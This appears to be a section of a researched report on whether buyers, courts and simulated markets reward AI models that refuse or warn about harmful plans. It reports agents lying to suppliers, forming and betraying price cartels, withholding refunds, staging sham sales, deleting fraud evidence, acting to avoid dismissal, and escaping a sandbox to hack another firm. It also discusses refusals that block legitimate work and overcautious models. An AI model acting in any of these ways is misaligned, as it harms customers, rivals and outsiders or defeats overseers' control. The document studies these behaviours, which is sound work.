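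Lying about a die is much less serious than poisoning a river, and an assistant that knows the details of a user's plan can be more persuasive than a short piece of general advice. Still, the result suggests that it is easier to talk people into misconduct than out of it. It also affects how to read the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who had received criticism were more willing to apologise than those who had received flattery. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the whole difference could come from flattery making people less willing to apologise.

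Some users also prefer not to say outright what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues let participants have a machine report their die rolls for them. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could give the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16% chose full honesty. Setting a general goal let them profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. In further experiments, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out explicit instructions to cheat.

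A warning takes away some of this comfort because it states what the plan involves. A factory owner who asks an assistant to "reduce disposal costs" may not want to read that the cheapest option would contaminate the drinking water. Warnings could therefore be less popular in business than they were in the Arena, where most users had nothing at stake.

### Ratings today and loyalty later

One objection to this evidence is that people may enjoy flattery today and tire of it within a month, or resent a refusal and later be glad of it. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the GPT-4o update gives this objection some support, and the company said afterward that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

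But users have to notice flattery before they can tire of it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Clients of bad financial advisers have the same difficulty.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* against training AI on users' approval. They point out that people say they value honesty but reward agreement when they rate a particular answer. They propose training a model on how its advice turns out, such as whether a business survives. But they warn that such a model might learn to deceive users for their own good, because false confidence can help people persevere. They would therefore make honesty a fixed constraint that a model could not sacrifice for approval or results.

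The evidence on whether users leave is better for refusals than for flattery. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether a refusal makes people less likely to continue a conversation. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever reply they get, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading. Language models choose their words partly at random, however, so the same model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. Kireyev used this randomness to compare users who had sent nearly identical prompts in public logs of conversations with 15 models. For one model, Koala-13B, the simple comparison suggested that refusals cut the chance of another message by 21 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

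The data allowed 13 precise estimates, some for the same model in different sets of conversations. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It shrank to 13 points for the November 2023 version and 10 for the January 2024 version.

Sending another message is an imperfect sign of loyalty, because a satisfied user may leave when the job is done and an annoyed one may stay to argue. For example, in one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed harder for it.

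None of this shows how many people cancel a subscription or permanently stop using an assistant. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. This suggests users can be unforgiving, but the figures cover only people who left, so they don't show how many met the same failure and stayed. A chatbot that misunderstands a question is also different from one that refuses on principle. A proper test would randomly assign users a more or less scrupulous assistant and count how many were still using it a year later.

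Even if refusals drive people away, the average loss to a developer could be small. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of responses in the Arena. If each one reduced the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, the average loss over all conversations would be about 0.3 percentage points. A developer could easily make up for that if its assistant were better in other ways.

Refusals hurt an assistant mostly with the users who want what it refuses to provide, and other developers can compete for them. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to estimate how refusals affect models' market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares overall, but they also refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. The estimates come from votes, not sales, but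 they suggest that a strict assistant can keep most of its users while the factory owner who wants help with the outfall turns to a weaker model that will provide it.

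## What corporate buyers, governments and courts reward

A factory owner who switches to an AI model that refuses fewer requests is choosing an adviser for one person, while a large company chooses one for thousands of employees and pays the fines if any of them misuse it. Companies may therefore want some of the refusals that individual users dislike.

### Why a company might pay for refusals

Suppose a salesperson at the retailer asks an AI assistant for a pitch that exaggerates what a warranty covers. The sale would earn the salesperson a $500 commission and the company a $2,000 profit. But pitches like this cost the company an average of $5,000 each in refunds, fines and lost customers. The company therefore loses $3,000 on average and would rather the assistant refused. Directors might want similar protection against a chief executive tempted to falsify the accounts.

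The assistant will also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. Using the same symbols as before, the value of its refusals to the company is

total of [p(F + R) − G] over every request it refuses

Mistaken refusals can cancel the benefit of justified ones. A harmless request carries no expected penalty, so refusing it costs the company G, the value of the work. Suppose the assistant refuses 20 warranty pitches a year, which saves the company $60,000, but also refuses 80 harmless requests. If the harmless requests are worth $500 each, the company loses $40,000 on them and gains $20,000 overall. If they are worth $1,000 each, it loses $80,000 on them and $20,000 overall.

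Some justified refusals also lower the total, such as the one that would cost the factory $3 million in the earlier example. A company that cared only about profit would want an adviser that refused its salespeople and helped its factory.

Companies also have reason to pay for an AI agent that behaves reliably when unsupervised. An agent that accesses another firm's computers without permission as a shortcut could expose its client to a lawsuit over something the client never asked for. Demand for this reliability should be strong, but it is demand for direct alignment, and an agent that reliably follows instructions will also follow the factory's instructions.

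A company under investigation might also show good faith by proving that it had bought a strict adviser and followed its advice. But if managers went ahead despite a warning, the warning would be written proof that they knew. Shapira and Zingales used internal documents to reconstruct DuPont's 1984 decision. A client that expects to ignore some warnings may therefore prefer an adviser that doesn't give them.

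### What institutions ask for when they buy

Contracts and payments are better evidence of what buyers want than general statements about responsible AI. A lawsuit has made public much of how the American government bought Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. Claude also received the highest level of cloud-security certification for unclassified work. The government clearly demands safety in the sense of protecting secrets and keeping intruders out.

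The government treated refusals more like a fault. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency needed fewer refusals, so Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to reduce them and make the model usable for the agency's work. That was probably the right outcome, since people who fight epidemics have legitimate questions about dangerous diseases.

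In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Under such a provision, a supplier has no contractual right to object to harm that the law permits. If DuPont had bought an AI adviser on these terms, the supplier could not have cited PFOA's toxicity to stop the company from using the adviser to plan production of the chemical, because the main American statute on toxic chemicals allowed that production.

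Evidence on private companies comes from Ramp, an expense-management firm that can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of them paid for Anthropic's products in April 2026 and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led. Ramp's economist still saw three threats to Anthropic, listed in the newsletter item *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Anthropic earns more when customers use more of its AI than they need, its service had recently deteriorated because it was short of computing capacity, and its plans had tripled the cost of processing images. All three concern price or reliability. But one economist's list is thin evidence, and a reputation for caution could be part of why Anthropic was ahead.

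### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to a natural test of refusal by an AI developer began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems kill without a person directing them. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

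Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. An adviser loyal only to the Pentagon might say the same, because an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people, including the Pentagon's own soldiers. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made forms of it possible that existing law had not anticipated. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but this restriction mainly protects the Americans under surveillance, who would have no say in the contract.

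Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

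Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier with its own views about warfare might change or disable the model during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case for the buyer in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A civilian client with urgent work would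 worry similarly about an adviser that might refuse halfway through.

In this case, however, the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. The dispute therefore tests a developer's refusal to permit certain uses more than a model's refusal to answer. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that some of Claude's built-in limits had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

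### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and Judge Lin found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. But she also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling protects a developer from punishment for its speech, but the developer can still lose the contract.

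The Pentagon's other designation, which rested on a 2018 procurement law, stayed in force. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whether or not they had a bad motive. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

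This reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some lawful military tasks. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until a court removes the designation, Anthropic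 can't supply the Pentagon, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use it for other purposes.

### What happened to sales

Consumers reacted within a day. Sensor Tower, which collects data on apps, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, compared with a usual daily change of 9%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775%.

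These percentages don't show how many people left. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 normally uninstalled the app each day, a rise of 295% would make it about four in 1,000. Trying a free app takes little effort, so this was a much easier protest than most boycotts. By mid-March, 9to5Mac was calling Claude's time at the top of the App Store brief.

Business customers worried more about the government than about ethics. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic, afraid and confused about what might happen to companies associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing for relief has a reason to estimate high, but even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the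 Pentagon agreement could have brought in per year, so most of the financial risk came from the restrictions rather than the lost agreement.

Much of that loss may never have happened, because Judge Lin temporarily blocked the wider measures on 26 March. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology after trying to ban the company, apparently because its new model, Mythos, was so capable. In April the company was discussing Mythos with White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports that the judge cited.

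Anthropic led OpenAI in the Ramp data two months later, but this may not have been a reward for refusing. The share of Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic had quadrupled over the previous year, an average growth rate of about 12% a month. At that rate, the share would have risen 3.7 points, from 30.7% in March to 34.4% in April. Axios gives the actual rise as 3.8%, apparently meaning percentage points, so April fits the existing trend. If the share had instead been rising by an equal number of points each month, the expected rise would have been only about 2.2 points, and April's would be unusually large. The figures are compatible with the dispute having had a large effect on business sales or none.

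It is also unclear what customers were reacting to. Trump's attack gave his opponents a reason to support Anthropic whatever they thought of autonomous weapons, and some of the anger was at OpenAI for taking the contract. OpenAI said it had obtained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed them in an internal memo as "safety theater". If OpenAI was right, the Pentagon replaced one supplier that had limits with another, and it objected less to the limits than to who would control them. If Amodei was right, the Pentagon rewarded the more compliant supplier.

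Anthropic also chose to refuse, presumably with some idea of what it could afford to lose. A developer that sold mainly to the military might have lost most of its business by refusing, so it would have been less likely to refuse. A better test would be a difference-in-differences comparison between defence contractors and similar companies with no government work. This would remove the general growth in demand for Claude and show how much business Anthropic lost because of the punishment. It would not measure any reward for refusing, since both groups heard the same news.

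### When courts make the developer pay

Courts can also penalise a developer whose AI is too compliant or too poorly controlled. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. In another private suit, filed that December, the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI has introduced parental controls and extra protections for teenagers. If plaintiffs win such cases, flattering a user's delusions could become expensive for the developer, even when the user enjoys it.

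These cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, but California's suit of 16 November concerns harm to an outsider. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calls the company a "public nuisance" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

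The state could act whether or not Hugging Face was OpenAI's customer, so a suit like this can replace some of the pressure that customers don't apply when the victim is a stranger. But Hugging Face was an unusually well-placed victim, because it is a technology company and OpenAI publicly announced the break-in. People who drink contaminated water may not learn about it for decades.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking back the profits would not be much of a deterrent by itself. If a practice earns G and the state recovers G with probability p, the company's average result is

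(1 − p) × G

which is positive unless the company is certain to be caught. With a one in three chance, it keeps two-thirds of the profit on average, and only a penalty of more than three times the profit would make the practice a losing bet. An order to change how OpenAI builds and tests its models could cost it a good deal more than the profits.

### Who pays for which harm

In the Hugging Face case, the developer says it did not want the AI to act as it did. A developer's liability is much less clear when an AI adviser does what its client wants, such as helping a factory dump waste. McKinsey's payments over its opioid work show that an adviser can be held responsible for a client's conduct, but prosecutors described the criminal part of that case as the first of its kind. The suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a killing could show how far courts will extend this responsibility to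 AI.

| Harm | Price for the developer | Price for the client |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's replies harm its own user | Lawsuits by users' families and other private plaintiffs | The client is the victim |
| An agent harms outsiders without instructions to | California's lawsuit | Possible liability if the client was running the agent |
| The client's plan harms its customers | Uncertain | Fines and often a large loss of reputation |
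| The client's plan harms outsiders illegally and comes to light | Uncertain | Fines, with little loss of reputation |
| The client's plan harms outsiders legally or in secret | None | None |

The first two rows give developers a financial reason to train models that protect vulnerable users and don't break into other people's computers. The third gives clients a reason to value an adviser that warns them, whether or not its developer is liable. In the fourth, a client has a reason to follow the warning only when the expected fine exceeds the gain.

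In the last row, a developer can lose the sale if its model refuses and faces no penalty if it helps. Stronger laws could move some of these harms into the fourth row, as later restrictions did for many toxic chemicals, but an adviser has to respond to the factory before the law changes.

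## What AI agents do, and earn, when told to maximise profit

A factory that dumps waste on its adviser's recommendation may not learn for decades whether the advice was profitable. Researchers can test this kind of question in hours by giving the same simulated business to a scrupulous AI agent and a ruthless one, then comparing their final bank balances. This requires measuring both how each agent behaved and how much it earned, but most experiments measure only behaviour.

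### Conduct under pressure

*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models as sales assistants in 32 situations, such as a diabetic customer asking about sugary supplements. In each situation, the products that earned the shop the most were the most likely to hurt the customer. Each situation came with five sets of instructions, ranging from one with no sales goal to one that made revenue the only measure of success and told the assistant to leave out warnings that might put a buyer off. One AI model played the customers. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the assistant's conduct from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a severe failure.

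Six of the eight models failed severely in between 17% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 41% (Grok 4.1) of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 2% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. The paper labels these as rates under the harshest instructions, but they may cover milder instructions too, because it counts more than 350 severe failures, and eight models in 32 situations make only 256 conversations at that level if each ran once. Claude Opus 4.5 scored its own conversations, which could have biased the results, but its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores, and a comparison with other judges found almost no favouritism.

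The models were not noticeably more careful when the possible harm was more serious. In five of the eight, harmful compliance rose with severity. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor.

Petrova and Burden measured conduct, not revenue, and misconduct can lose a business money. In one of their worst conversations, Gemini 3 Pro recommended a $99.99 cleaning product that it had described in its reasoning as potentially lethal. It told the customer to flood the bathroom with it, then added charges the customer hadn't agreed to. The shop would have made $84 on the cleaner and could then have faced a lawsuit over a death, so an assistant this reckless is a bad choice even for an owner who cares only about profit.

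Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested a wider range of business decisions with EconSafeBench, a benchmark of 828 cases. Agents managed investment portfolios, wages and prices on a shopping platform, among other things, and the violations covered include the retailer's hidden fee. The agents acted through software tools, so in most cases a program could check their actions as well as their words. Eight models broke the rules in 8.5 to 40.6% of the actions they took. Violations were most common where the goal was in direct tension with a legal limit, as when an agent had to cut labour costs without going below the minimum wage.

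The most useful finding for a buyer comes from a test that capped how much of a portfolio an agent could put into one risky asset. All eight models refused when a user explicitly asked them to breach the cap. When the agents had only a target for returns and nobody mentioned breaking the rule, two of them exceeded the cap in more than 90% of cases. A client who tests an adviser by making improper requests could therefore misjudge it. The agents' behaviour also suits clients who would rather set a profit goal than ask for cheating, as many people do when they delegate to a machine.

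Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. In the portfolio test, no agent broke the limit in the first ten periods. In the next ten, when lawful trades could no longer meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. Agents whose target stayed the same never broke the limit, so the rising target was the cause. In the wage test, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Three models kept paying the legal wage, and five underpaid in 47 to 100% of their decisions.

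In these tests, an agent could succeed only by breaking the law. They therefore show what an agent does when a manager sets a target that can't be met legally, but not how often lawful firms face such targets. They also don't compare earnings. Underpaying saves 120 yuan per worker, but this is profitable only if the expected fine and back pay total less than that, and the benchmark includes neither.

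Other experiments put the agent inside a firm that is already in trouble. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model manages the accounts of a company that has lost money for three years in a row, and is told that it will be dismissed if the losses continue. The paper ran the test five times with each of four models and concludes that models recognise the threat and can take malicious action to escape it. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), agents told to put profitability first deleted messages from an employee who had discovered fraud and planned to report it. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, models played the head of a financial firm that could repay its debts with customers' money. The models differed widely in how readily they took the money, and they responded to changes in expected profit and regulation as economic theory predicts.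 This suggests that the low chance of punishment in most simulations is one cause of the misconduct they record.

### Training a model to win customers

A developer can also apply the pressure in training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. El and Zou did the same for election messages and social media posts.

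Finally, the trained models competed against their untrained versions on new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

| Model and training | Win rate in sales (50% is a tie) | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
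| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version whose sales rose by 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

The table gives little reason to think the deception produced the sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half after training on winning pitches, but its win rate barely changed. In the last row, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, about one extra pitch in 300. Even if every one of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.32 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the rest must have come from something else, such as livelier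 writing.

Deception could have mattered more in the other two tasks. When trained on both signals, Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share, and disinformation in its messages rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Qwen's social media posts gained 7.5 points of engagement, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. By the same reasoning, those extra false posts could account for at most about two-fifths of the engagement gain. But Llama's posts also became more engaging, even though the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

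The gain in persuasion seems to be real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases. But they only compared pitches and didn't buy anything, so the result doesn't account for customers who would return a product because it wasn't as described.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Training on customers' choices can make a model somewhat more deceptive, even when deception adds little to sales and the model is instructed to stay truthful. A developer who noticed the deception could probably train it out with little loss of sales, but the danger is that a developer who measures only sales won't notice it.

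### A year of running vending machines

The best-known test that measures both conduct and earnings is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business roles. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the money in the bank, which is all that counts towards its score. A model's score is its average result over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

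Some agents behaved badly while earning record scores. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February 2026, against $5,478 for the previous leader, Gemini 3. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model noted it had saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds, and that it got a 40% price cut by lying to a supplier. The refunds are too small to explain a lead of about $2,500, but the price cut might explain much of the lead if it applied to many orders.

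Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as more aligned than earlier Claude models but much worse at the vending business than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but it may simply have been a weaker model, since it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, where honesty is no handicap. Misconduct returned with Fable 5, which told a supplier that a rival distributor was "quoting lower". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

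In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines in the same place, share the same customers and can email one another. The July 2026 round had three. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives their final balances as about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 on top with $11,182, but that is its score when playing alone.)

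Sol won partly by double-crossing its rivals. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If 300 customers a day each bought one bottle from the cheapest seller, three sellers charging $2.15 would split the customers evenly and make 100 × $0.65 = $65 each, while a seller who alone charged $2.14 would make 300 × $0.64 = $192.

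Yet Sol treated its customers better than Opus 5 did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Sol paid $655 in refunds over six Arena runs and Opus 5 paid $8.54. The difference is about $108 a run, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance. Sol, the winner, was therefore fairly honest with customers about refunds, but it was willing to join a cartel against them and was dishonest with the cartel's other members. No agent in that round was honest throughout, so we can't tell from it what an honest agent would have earned.

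### Intent, error and profit in the Arena

Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who studied these agents with Andon Labs, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that withholding refunds and fixing prices "was not an accident". The agents did it to maximise profit, and nobody had told them either to cut corners or not to.

A larger study suggests that much of the other misconduct may be carelessness. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents from 13 models in 20 Arena runs. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to collude or a false statement of fact. About two-thirds of these were false statements, mostly about past payments and deliveries. Agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank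 records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues found no false statement where the agent's recorded reasoning confirmed that it intended to deceive, although they had only summaries of that reasoning. The misconduct that was confirmed as intentional mostly involved collusion, which fits Soltes's account.

An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the usual odds of sending one back. An agent running low on stock had about 1.6 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned email, though that result weakened when other AI models classified the emails.

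Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how profitable a model was and how often its emails were misaligned. This is weak evidence that misconduct doesn't pay, because with only 12 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. The profits also came from the version of the game without competitors, so they don't show whether agents made money by sending misaligned emails.

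### Sham sales in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, tests the newest models. Six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops for 90 simulated days, and the model under test runs one of the roasters. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, at $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. Sonnet's results varied so much that its lead over Astra could easily be luck.

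None of the tested models misbehaved in these runs. Sonnet made much of its money by pressing the farmers for lower prices, and Sugiura and colleagues point out that its lead was largely a transfer from the farms. A model can therefore earn well at its suppliers' expense through lawful bargaining.

Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 of revenue, but neither would be richer because each owed the other the same amount. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of Astra each took part in such a trade in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two. Sonnet faced the same target and refused every time because the trade had no economic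 substance.

Sonnet earned the most and was also the one that refused to cheat, which is good evidence that a model can be both honest and commercially capable. This doesn't show whether refusing to cheat lowers earnings, because the runs that measured Sonnet's earnings had no revenue target and no sham trades to turn down.

A second version shows more clearly how misconduct responds to what it earns. The target was now profit, and the trick was that a firm counts a sale as profit at once but treats the goods it buys as an asset until it sells them. One Astra sold another a kilogram of green coffee that had cost $7 for $12,000, and bought a similar kilogram back at the same price. On paper,

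profit = $12,000 − $7 = $11,993

and the overpriced coffee sat in the storeroom as an asset worth $12,000. Inflated trades like this took place in 6 of 12 runs. When the rules required firms to write their stock down to market prices at the end, the trades stopped paying and took place in only 1 of 12. A single added sentence, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, also stopped the inflated trades.

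The agents adapted to the stricter accounting rules. Near the end, two Astras stopped selling speciality coffee to the shops and instead sold it to each other at the highest price the rules allowed.

### When ethical training makes an adviser too cautious

A scrupulous adviser might also cost its client money in decisions that harm nobody. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), Ouyang, Yun and Zheng studied the risk attitudes of 30 language models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Some of this training improved their forecasts of companies' investment, but too much made the forecasts so cautious that a firm relying on them could seriously underinvest.

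Suppose the retailer considers 20 new shops a year, and each would earn it $50,000 on average after allowing for the chance of failure. An overcautious adviser that fails to recommend five of them costs the retailer $250,000 a year without preventing any harm to customers or the environment. If caution about risk and ethical restraint come from the same training, a client that switches to a less cautious adviser may also get a less ethical one. The market would then select against ethics even though clients were only trying to avoid excessive caution.

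This cost is probably avoidable. A developer can in principle train a model that firmly refuses to poison a river but is still willing to take the risk of opening a shop. The finding that moderate ethical training improved forecasts also counts against any simple trade-off. Buyers therefore need to know how well a particular developer has separated caution about harm from caution about money.

Models trained to be agreeable can make a related mistake. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude offered metal cubes to enthusiastic customers without researching the price, so it sold some potentially profitable items at a loss. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a brand of mandarin orange. This was an older model. Real customers seem to have found it easy to exploit, and its failures were nearly the opposite of those in simulated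 shops, where agents formed cartels and left refunds unpaid.

### What simulated markets leave out

A harmful plan pays when its gain exceeds the expected penalty, or G > p(F + R). In most of these simulations nobody investigates, so the chance of being caught, p, is close to zero and almost any gain makes the plan profitable. The agents can tell that a penalty is unlikely. In one Arena run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

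Opus 5 saved about $108 a run compared with Sol by not paying refunds, assuming both owed about the same, but losing a few customers as a result would have cancelled the saving. At a profit of $0.65 a bottle, that would take 166 lost sales over the year, or roughly one every two days. People who lose money in a vending machine tend to avoid it afterwards, and they may tell their colleagues.

Lawsuits and investigators matter more for cartels. Li and colleagues note that American and European law treats an agreement to fix prices as an offence even if nobody keeps to it, so breaking the agreement by one cent would not have been a defence for Sol. A real supplier would also be harder to fool twice about a rival's lower quote, whereas a simulated one may not remember or check.

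All these omissions favour misconduct, but they distort some kinds more than others. Nearly all the victims in the simulations are the firm's customers, suppliers or rivals. Most of them can respond, and real firms that cheat their customers or investors lose a good deal of reputation, so leaving reputation out matters here. It would hardly matter if Vending-Bench simulated pollution, because polluters lose little reputation. Only the missing fines would then make the misconduct look too profitable.

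A better test would start with two versions of the same model that differ only in their willingness to carry out harmful plans. Each version would run the retailer and the factory for several simulated years. Customers would remember bad treatment, leave and warn others. Investigators would inspect at random and after complaints, and courts would impose fines some years later. People downstream would suffer from the waste but buy nothing. Each version would also run the businesses with no harmful plans available, to reveal any difference in ordinary skill or caution. The cost of scruples is then

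(scrupulous − unscrupulous profit, no harmful plans) − (scrupulous − unscrupulous profit, harmful plans available)

If the difference is positive, scruples cost the client money; if it is negative, they save the client money. Calculating it would have shown whether Opus 4.8 earned less because it was honest or because it was less capable.

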